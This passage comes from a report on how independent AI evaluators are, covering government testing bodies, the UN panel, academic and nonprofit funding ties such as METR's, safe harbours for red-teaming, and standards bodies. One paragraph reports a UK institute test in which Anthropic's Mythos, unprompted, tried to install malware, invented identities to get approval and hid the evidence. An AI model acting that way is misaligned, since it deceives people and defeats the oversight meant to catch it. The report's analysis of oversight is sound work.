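| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
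|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Taxes, about £66 million a year | Taxes, $10 million a year | The EU budget |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines |
| Who appoints the head | The government department it belongs to | The administration | The European Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the Office insists |

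The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with the legal power to require access. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Office, which is part of the Commission, may demand documents from a developer. It may also evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied or if it is investigating a risk on the scale of the whole EU market. The Commission can require access to source code and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

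A developer can't punish the AI Office for a harsh report by refusing to let it back in. But the Office needs staff who know what to ask for, and it is part of the European Commission rather than a separate legal entity. The Commission, which can fine developers, also wants more AI companies in Europe and has to deal with American governments that dislike European rules. Commissioners could decide not to use a power even if the Office's experts thought they should.

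### Political control of the US centre

In April 2026 the Trump administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the US centre, and removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. A recent job at a developer can be a good reason not to appoint someone, but it may not fully explain the removal, because the centre employed Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI.

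Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent head and was still not publishing. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to please the industry, while others hope that the centre will gain money and prominence. Both may happen, because closer contact with the president's advisers could help the centre gain support and also give the advisers more influence over its findings.

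The US government can stop a developer from offering a model, but the centre does not control that power. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested the model involved a few days earlier, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders, in which those tests had little influence. Independent findings achieve little if the people with legal powers can ignore them and the public cannot read them.

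The House science committee has unanimously approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish would do more to protect its judgement.

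### The UK institute and its access to models

The UK institute's budget is about eight times that of its US counterpart according to Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. The lower figure probably also counts a loan that the US centre received. Transformer also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found in their recent models, but none that the US centre found.

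British ministers still have considerable control over the institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. An elected minister is entitled to set a public body's priorities, and Kyle said the institute's work would not change. But the institute doesn't fully control its own agenda, and the minister who can set its priorities was also seeking cooperation from a company it tests.

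The institute's leaders also have close ties to government. Its founding director moved to a more senior post in the same department, and Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Holding both posts helps Leung bring the institute's findings to the prime minister, but it also means helping to produce evidence that may undermine the policies Leung advises on.

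A foreign government can also interfere with the institute's access to models, because the institute relies on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. The institute wrote that month that Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). British ministers have not confirmed an American block, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presents one as fact.

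On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The government did not propose to make access compulsory. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (quoted in ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

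Despite these weaknesses, the institute has published findings that developers are unlikely to have welcomed. In August 2026, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described a test in which Anthropic's Mythos, without specific instructions to do so, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people's approval and then tried to hide the evidence. The institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting.

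An examiner afraid of losing access would have had good reason to leave out that last judgement or describe the behaviour more mildly, so the published finding is better evidence of the institute's independence than anything in its description of itself. This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic often publicises its models' dangers and may object to such findings less than another company would. Outsiders also can't see which findings the institute decided not to publish. A good test would be whether developers keep giving the institute early access after harsh reports. The uncertainty over access in September came soon after the report, but press accounts attribute it to the White House rather than to a developer's displeasure.

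### Governments as customers, investors and promoters

A government can take no money from AI developers and still want them to succeed. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The British government has used frontier models to find more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own computer systems. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a government that tests a model it plans to use carries out a second-party check. Customers have good reason to look for faults, but a government that depends on a model for its cyber defences would also suffer if a finding forced the developer to withdraw the model.

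Governments also invest in AI. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Britain's public research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. These investments create a weaker conflict of interest than shares in a frontier developer would, because Intel doesn't build frontier models and much of the British money is for research.

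The wish to promote a national industry probably matters more. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that the country is in a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre that tests the models as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial systems. An official who has to both promote the industry and test its models must decide what to do when a serious finding would hold back a company that the government wants to win.

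The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated the nuclear power industry. In 1974, Congress broke it up and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the US centre out of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, to a department such as Energy, State or War. But the Department of War buys frontier AI, so moving the centre there would replace the conflict of interest from promoting the industry with one from being its customer. An agency responsible only for oversight would avoid both conflicts.

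### When governments should do the testing themselves

Governments could leave the testing to private evaluators and only supervise them. Stein and colleagues argue that a government should first consider how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. If the audit is critical, they argue, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it. For other audits, efficiency matters more, so the government should consider who already has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could most easily acquire them.

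In nine American case studies, public bodies did more of the auditing where risks and costs were high. Aviation officials help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, which is less dangerous and comes in far more varieties, private auditors do most of the work and officials check the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for the most serious AI risks, especially when the tests require access to a model's internal workings. A report on how a model could help someone build a weapon is itself dangerous, and government staff can have the security clearance to handle it. There are also few frontier developers, so a public body could manage the number of tests. Under public supervision, private firms could audit management and security and run tests that only put questions to a finished model. A large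 jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work.

The argument relies on the untested assumption that existing industries divide the work sensibly, and aviation gives some reason for doubt. The Federal Aviation Administration had full legal powers, but it came to rely on Boeing's judgement and let the company's employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later criticised the agency for delegating too much to Boeing.

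The US centre's experience suggests that if a government can suppress its testing body's findings, moving a test from a private evaluator to that body could reduce what the public learns. The case for public testing is strongest when the body has a protected budget, a head whom politicians cannot easily dismiss, and a right to publish everything that is not dangerous. Letting private evaluators repeat some of the less sensitive tests would also help, because the public would not have to rely on one institution.

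### The UN scientific panel on AI

An intergovernmental body depends less on any one government, but it has to satisfy many of them. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI for governments. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and member states appoint them from a list the secretary-general draws up. The panel does not inspect developers and cannot compel them to disclose anything, so its value depends on whether people trust its reading of the evidence.

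Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report did not establish the panel's independence from industry or states. The report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It did not give the amounts or any conditions of the funding, or include declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

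The General Assembly's resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, which partly answers the criticism. But if those disclosures stay inside the UN, officials can manage the conflicts while readers have no way to judge them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a committee review declarations in confidence. The EU's AI Act requires public declarations from the members of its own scientific panel, so publication is feasible for experts on AI.

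Tucker and colleagues also found that the panel relied on evidence from the companies it was assessing. The panel warned in its report that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but it based many of its claims about what AI can do on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or organisations close to them. The panel may have had little choice, because developers hold much of the evidence, but it could have marked which claims came from developers and which had outside confirmation, so that readers could weigh them differently.

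States could influence the panel through its members, funding and timetable, which requires its reports to be ready for a UN conference on AI governance. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could also change the text of the reports. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the summary harder for them to disown but gives them a chance to weaken it. The critics want the UN to pool the panel's funding so that no country's donation pays for a particular piece of work. They also want it to separate the panel's scientists from the secretariat, which is in a UN office with its own policy aims.

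They also object that the report smoothed over disagreements among its members, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". Publishing minority views would help readers notice outside pressure, because a government or company would find it harder to silence every dissenting member than to soften jointly agreed wording. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

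## Universities, public-interest groups and civil society

University laboratories, nonprofit evaluators and newspapers are outside the direct control of the British technology secretary, who could rename the UK institute, and the White House, which could remove the head of the US centre. But they depend on other people's money, and because they have no legal power to demand evidence from developers, they often need a developer's permission to get it.

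Universities, public-interest groups such as METR and wider civil society can all examine AI systems, but they are good at different tasks. Academics invent tests and check whether existing tests measure what people think they measure. Nonprofit evaluators can run such tests inside a developer if the developer lets them in. Unions, campaigners and journalists look into AI because it affects the people they represent or write for, and they mostly study finished products and the harm those products cause. Members of all these groups may advise legislators or join standards committees, but none can write binding rules, settle disputes or fine companies. Unions and consumer groups come closest to enforcement because they can take companies to court.

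### Tenure and peer review

A tenured professor can lose her job only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial emergency at the university. If her study embarrasses a developer and the developer complains, the university cannot easily dismiss her for what she found. Peer review protects readers, because other specialists read a paper and can ask for missing evidence before a journal or conference accepts it.

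Tenure does not protect the doctoral students and researchers on short contracts who run many of the experiments. Joan Donovan, who studied online misinformation at Harvard without a faculty post, alleged in 2023 that the university had closed her project to protect its relationship with Meta. Two years earlier, the charity of Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife had pledged $500 million to Harvard. Harvard denied the allegation and said that its rules required a faculty member to lead the project. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a tenured professor would have met that requirement.

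Peer reviewers can criticise a method, but they can rarely repeat a test on a model the public cannot use. Some reviewers also work for developers. Review takes months, so AI researchers usually post their papers online before review.

Universities have rules on conflicts of interest. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), for example, sets requirements for disclosing, reviewing and reporting them. A procedure like this can deal with a professor who owns shares in the company she studies. It is less suited to a department where everyone relies on the same company for computing power, because there may be no one without a conflict to take over the work.

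### Academic dependence on technology companies

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known count of academics' ties to technology companies, though it is now several years old. It examined the CVs of 135 computer science faculty members who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto, looking for funding from 14 large technology companies, including Google's parent, Microsoft and OpenAI. Wired reported the results of an early version in October 2020. Of the 83 people whose funding could be established, 48 (58%) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from at least one of the companies. The share was also 58% in a smaller group of 33 academics who wrote about the ethics of AI, and it rose to 97% (32 of the 33) when other ties such as internships and joint appointments were counted.

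The first figure leaves out 52 people whose funding the researchers could not trace. If none of them had taken company money, the share among all 135 would be 36%, and if all of them had, it would be 74%. The count covered whole careers, so a small fellowship from years earlier weighed as much as a large current grant. The count does not show whether funded academics reached different conclusions from others. The best evidence that sponsors affect results comes from medicine.

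Later studies measured industry's influence in other ways. Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues reported in 2023 that industry's presence among authors of research on language processing grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson wrote in *Science* the same year that about 70% of new PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. These figures mostly predate the investment boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so universities may depend on industry even more now.

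The figures on jobs may matter more than those on grants. A student who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. Her supervisor, even one with tenure and no company funding, will not want to spoil her chances of being hired.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who helped organise a staff walkout there in 2018, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that companies can shape academic work without interfering in it. In her account, modern AI needs computing power and data that a few companies own. Academics who want to work on the most advanced systems have to get these from the companies, through credits, joint appointments or collaborations. They then have a reason to avoid research questions that could end the arrangement.

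Drawing on Whittaker's argument, Adan and colleagues ask in their framework whether evaluators could test a model aggressively without risking their access to it. Several companies offer researchers credits for using their models or computers. A professor with $50,000 of credits can run tests she could not otherwise afford, but she risks losing the credits if the company can cancel them at short notice.

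Public money would reduce this dependence, though Whittaker doubted that a government research cloud would if the government rented the computers from the same companies. Governments can also use grants to put pressure on recipients. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard in a dispute over how the university ran itself, and a federal judge later ruled against the freeze.

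Whittaker's argument applies less to research that needs little computing power. Two of the twelve African projects in Adan and colleagues' study ran no models. One criticised a medical benchmark, and the other reviewed research on AI in African universities. Both teams had full control over how they framed the work. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed only public access for *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's product was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study the next year found that the companies named in *Gender Shades* had greatly reduced their errors.

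Researchers with ties to a company can sometimes still criticize it. Gebru was working at Microsoft when she published that study, in which she tested Microsoft's software and two other products. Two years later, though, she left Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her.

Universities are well suited to developing tests, checking other people's methods and studying products that anyone can use. They are less suited to examining unreleased models, because that work needs a developer's cooperation and tends to attract people who might want a job with the developer.

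### METR's money

A nonprofit evaluator lacks tenure, so its independence depends more on its funding. METR has drawn the most attention because Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their internal systems. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. It became a separate organisation in 2023. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

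METR once said, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its tests of those models as informal pilots. By October 2026, however, Anthropic was citing METR's reviews of its risk reports as part of its effort to be publicly accountable. A research group's ties to developers matter more when a company uses the group's work to reassure the public.

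The table shows METR's position on the main kinds of support, mostly from METR's own website.

| Kind of support | METR's position |
|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Says it has never accepted any |
| Gifts from frontier developers' employees | Now refuses them, but was once open to some |
| Free use of developers' models | Accepts a "significant" amount |
| Money from governments | Accepts it from the UK AI Security Institute and, for technical advice, the EU AI Office |
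| Gifts from foundations, individuals and pooled funds | Accepts them as its main source of income |

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from AI developers' employees. Its founder had earlier told potential donors, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR would consider such gifts as long as the employees were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She cited this policy and free access to models as examples of METR's conflicting incentives. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. This wording does not obviously cover a former employee who still owns shares, or an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR.

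Free access to models is harder to give up. METR could use donations to buy access to a released model at the normal price, but only the developer can provide an unreleased one. Any evaluator of unreleased models therefore depends on the developer to some extent. Anthropic's condition against operational dependence makes sense only if it means that the evaluator must be able to survive without the company.

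METR has become much more financially secure, and could now lose a large donor without having to close soon afterwards. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, CNBC reported. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but $71 million equals more than five years of contributions at the 2024 level. METR also had a small staff to pay, with fewer than 50 full-time employees in October.

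But METR also has to compete for staff with developers, who pay extremely well. elizabethbarnes described hiring as the main limit on METR's research and fundraising as one limit on hiring. A nonprofit that must match rising salaries can come to rely on a few very rich donors, many of whom made their money in technology.

### The criticism of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable one. Two days later, the writer Kevin Bass published a long post on X accusing METR of a financial conflict of interest. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the post called for a congressional investigation and drew nearly five million views.

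Bass's argument was about Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who owned shares in Anthropic and funded Good Ventures, a foundation, and Coefficient Giving, an organisation that directs grants. Bass claimed that these two bodies supported METR, so wealth that depended on Anthropic's success was helping to pay Anthropic's evaluator. He also claimed that Moskovitz's money paid for alarming journalism about AI and that this journalism raised Anthropic's value. Protos did not verify the claims.

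Other evidence supports parts of the story. According to Protos, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation held all the shares and that he and Tuna did not benefit personally. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

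The link to METR is less clear. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears on METR's list of supporters, though METR says it has many others. The list includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, but does not identify their contributors. METR may receive some of Moskovitz's money indirectly through these funds, but the list does not show how much.

Two other entries on the list have ties to Anthropic that are easier to document. METR thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. It also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors on which grants to make. One of those donors, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell what share of METR's budget such donors supply.

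Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI, discloses more. Its *Funders* list gives the date and amount of each gift of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million for general support in October 2026 alone, which may worry readers, but the list lets them see how large the financial tie is.

Critics also pointed to personal relationships. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR's team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, oversaw AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy.

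Both organisations have rules for such ties. Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends and former employers where these might create a conflict, and update the list every year. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. Barnes wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict. She also disclosed that she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, though she doubted it was enforceable. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not enforce such agreements. Until then, the head of an evaluator had a formal reason to avoid criticising a company she might assess, and METR's accounts would not have shown this.

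METR's conflict policy, as Protos quotes it, also says that METR has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but only partly answers the charge about donors, because aiming for independent funders does not exclude a donor who owns shares in Anthropic.

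METR's published work is better evidence of its independence, but how much each finding shows depends on which company it hurts. Its August report on the Hugging Face attack was damaging to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so donors with Anthropic shares had little reason to mind. METR's report on the weaknesses it found at Anthropic in March is a better test, because an evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic would have had a reason to omit them or play them down. One such report does not prove that METR is independent, but it is more evidence than Bass offered that donors had changed a finding.

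### Donors who own shares in a developer

A foundation that owns shares in Anthropic is not Anthropic, but people disagree about how much that matters for an evaluator it supports.

One view is that money from a company's shares is less of a threat to independence once the company no longer controls it. Anthropic cannot cancel a foundation's grant after a critical report or ask for the shares back. The donor cannot spend the foundation's gains on himself, and may have chosen to pay for evaluations because he fears what AI could do. Such a donor would waste his money by paying for false reassurance. A rule against all wealth from technology companies would also exclude many people willing to pay for this work, and evaluators might then turn to the developers themselves for funding.

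The opposing view is that the donor still has a stake in the result. Suppose a foundation owns $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and a harsh report cuts the company's value by 5%. The foundation loses $385 million, more than five times what METR raised in its record six months. No one at the foundation gets poorer, but it has less money for causes its staff care about deeply, so they could sincerely believe that a gentler report would do more good. The evaluator's staff can see this too, and they will need another grant in a few years.

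A donor who still owns shares in an AI developer stands to lose money if an evaluator criticises the company. Selling the shares and giving away the cash removes that financial interest, although the donor may still have friends at the company. Selling is therefore the cleanest solution, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

The proportion of the evaluator's income that comes from such donors also matters. If a shareholder's foundation supplies 3% of the budget, the evaluator can easily do without it. But as with pooled industry money, many small gifts can add up to a large part of the budget, and the donors have a common interest if they all own shares in the same developer.

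On balance, a shareholder's donation threatens an evaluator's independence less than a developer's fee does, because the developer cannot use the donation as a reward or punishment. But the tie still makes the evaluator look less independent, and the evaluator should disclose it when reporting on that developer. Publishing each large donor's gift and any known stake in a developer would let readers judge the problem for themselves.

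The issue will probably grow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees plan to donate shares. If a large part of that money goes to AI safety, most donors to a nonprofit that examines Anthropic could be people who became rich from the company, even if the nonprofit refuses gifts from current employees.

### A shared school of thought

Some critics think that evaluators and developers' safety staff are too alike, whoever pays them. Many people in both groups have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its supporters consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks.

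Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes this charge against the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of evaluators behind the AEF-1 standard. In November the Forum published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. Bak-Coleman found that many of its twelve member organisations share people and funders. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose funds support METR. Bak-Coleman makes exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. He also regards the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a crank claim, so he objects to the group's beliefs as well as its connections.

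Shared beliefs could distort oversight even if every evaluator were honest. People who think loss of control over AI is the greatest danger will design tests for it, and may pay less attention to discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. Kalkar and colleagues complain that American laws and bills on independent verification treat safety mainly as a matter of catastrophic risk, and that few people are working out how to verify systems that cause everyday harm. Developers may find this convenient, since Anthropic, for example, can welcome an examination of whether a future model might escape its control while few people examine how employers use the current one.

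Similar evaluators are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they all trained in the same place and use the same tests, that chance could be close to 20%, and the public would learn little more from their agreement than from a single report. METR and Redwood Research have examined OpenAI together, and METR's staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist. Their joint report should probably not count as two separate opinions.

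However, a shared outlook does not always favour the company. People who believe that AI could kill everyone have a strong motive to look for danger in it, and some of them think that Anthropic should not be building frontier models at all. Examiners in other fields also share training with the people they examine. Aircraft inspectors and designers both study engineering, for example, and less knowledgeable inspectors would not make passengers safer.

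METR has also published at least one finding that is evidence against the idea that its outlook makes it exaggerate what AI can do. In a randomised trial in 2025, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and allowed them to use AI tools on about half. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use the tools. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is still relevant here because an evaluator eager to show that AI was powerful would have preferred the opposite.

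Having evaluators with different outlooks examine the same developer would be more useful than a ban on people with a particular philosophy, which would be unworkable and unfair. A security firm, a public health department and a civil rights group would ask different questions, so they would be less likely to miss the same problems. Funders could also pay people who doubt an evaluator's assumptions to repeat its most important tests.

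### Unions, campaigners and journalists

Groups in wider civil society often have few ties to developers, and some are openly hostile to them. Developers therefore find these groups hard to silence but have little reason to help them. The groups usually have to work with the public product, leaked documents, or the experience of people affected by an AI system.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. They used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis, but ProPublica had published its data, so other researchers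 could test both sides' claims.

The journalists got the scores because a public body was using the software. No public records law requires a private company such as OpenAI to release its test results. Vox's 2024 report on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements relied on documents from former employees. Journalists can promise such sources confidentiality and do not need a developer's approval to publish, so they can sometimes report what an embedded evaluator has agreed to keep secret.

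News organisations have their own conflicts of interest, however. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over its use of articles. Philanthropy also pays for some reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received most of its funding from Coefficient Giving as of 2025, according to Protos, but says that donors do not control its reporting.

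Unions represent people who use AI at work or who are subject to its decisions. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered the taxi companies Uber and Ola to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected their work. A British drivers' union had supported the cases. European data protection law gave the drivers a right to information about themselves, so the companies could not refuse access in the way a developer can refuse an evaluator. But that right would not let a union inspect a frontier model. Unions also want to protect their members' jobs, so they are not neutral about automation.

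Legal costs can limit these groups more than a lack of technical skill does. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group reported that hate speech was increasing on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to pay for lawyers, and a smaller one might have withdrawn its report.

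### A safe harbour for researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed as a remedy that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

The first promise is a legal safe harbour, under which the developer agrees not to sue a researcher who follows published rules for finding and reporting flaws. American researchers mainly worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, and a copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. A researcher who gets around a model's safeguards may fear that a court would apply one of these laws to her, even if the developer would probably lose the case.

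The second promise is a technical safe harbour, under which the developer agrees not to close a researcher's account for the same kind of work. Safety research can look like misuse, because both may involve asking a model for dangerous information hundreds of times. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that the developer could offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts it closes.

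A company can end a research project more quickly by closing the researchers' accounts than by suing them. In August 2021 Facebook shut the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had donated, which cut off their access to the platform without a court case. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

A consumer group testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers might have its researchers open accounts in which they pretend to be 14, although the terms of service forbid false information. The company could then close the accounts and threaten legal action before the test was finished. A safe harbour would protect the researchers from this if they followed the agreed rules, such as using no real child's data and reporting urgent dangers privately first.

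How useful the promise was would depend on the details of those rules. If researchers had to keep every finding secret until the company had fixed the problem, the company could delay publication forever. A fixed period, such as 90 days, would give the company time to act without letting it block publication. The company also should not be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith, since it has a reason to doubt the motives of anyone who embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted independent review of disputes over access.

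Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years, and the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But much research on AI, such as testing for bias, is not about security in the usual sense. A statute would be more dependable than a company's promise, which the company could withdraw and which cannot bind prosecutors or other people who might sue.

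A safe harbour would not give researchers money or access to anything a developer keeps private. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks, and the company needs a legal reason to refuse. A similar right for frontier models would help university teams and well-organised nonprofits most, because they could meet the security requirements. A journalist or a small union probably could not, and would still need a safe harbour to test the public product without losing an account or facing a lawsuit.

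## Standards bodies

Outside researchers who test a chatbot have to decide for themselves what counts as a failure, and the company can reject their choice. A technical standard settles such questions in advance with written definitions, methods or requirements that many organisations agree to use. Anyone can call a document a standard, and evaluators wrote one, AEF-1, themselves. The press also calls SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned, a standards body. But ISO, IEC and their European counterparts have more authority because governments rely on their work in legislation. Kalkar and colleagues note that many American laws and bills on AI evaluators rely on existing standards and guidance.

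### How a standard is made

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, so a company that wants to influence a standard joins its national committee. A national body proposes a project, and if SC 42 takes it up, a working group drafts the text and tries to reach consensus. A convenor runs the group, and an editor maintains the draft. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication.

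CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, set up a similar committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Some of its work has unusual legal force. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard benefits from a presumption that it complies with the matching part of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission set out the normal procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

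1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements of the Act. It did so in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
2. Experts whom the national bodies appoint draft the text in JTC 21's working groups.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
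5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only from then on.

Commission officials attend the meetings and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do not draft the standards. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after publication.

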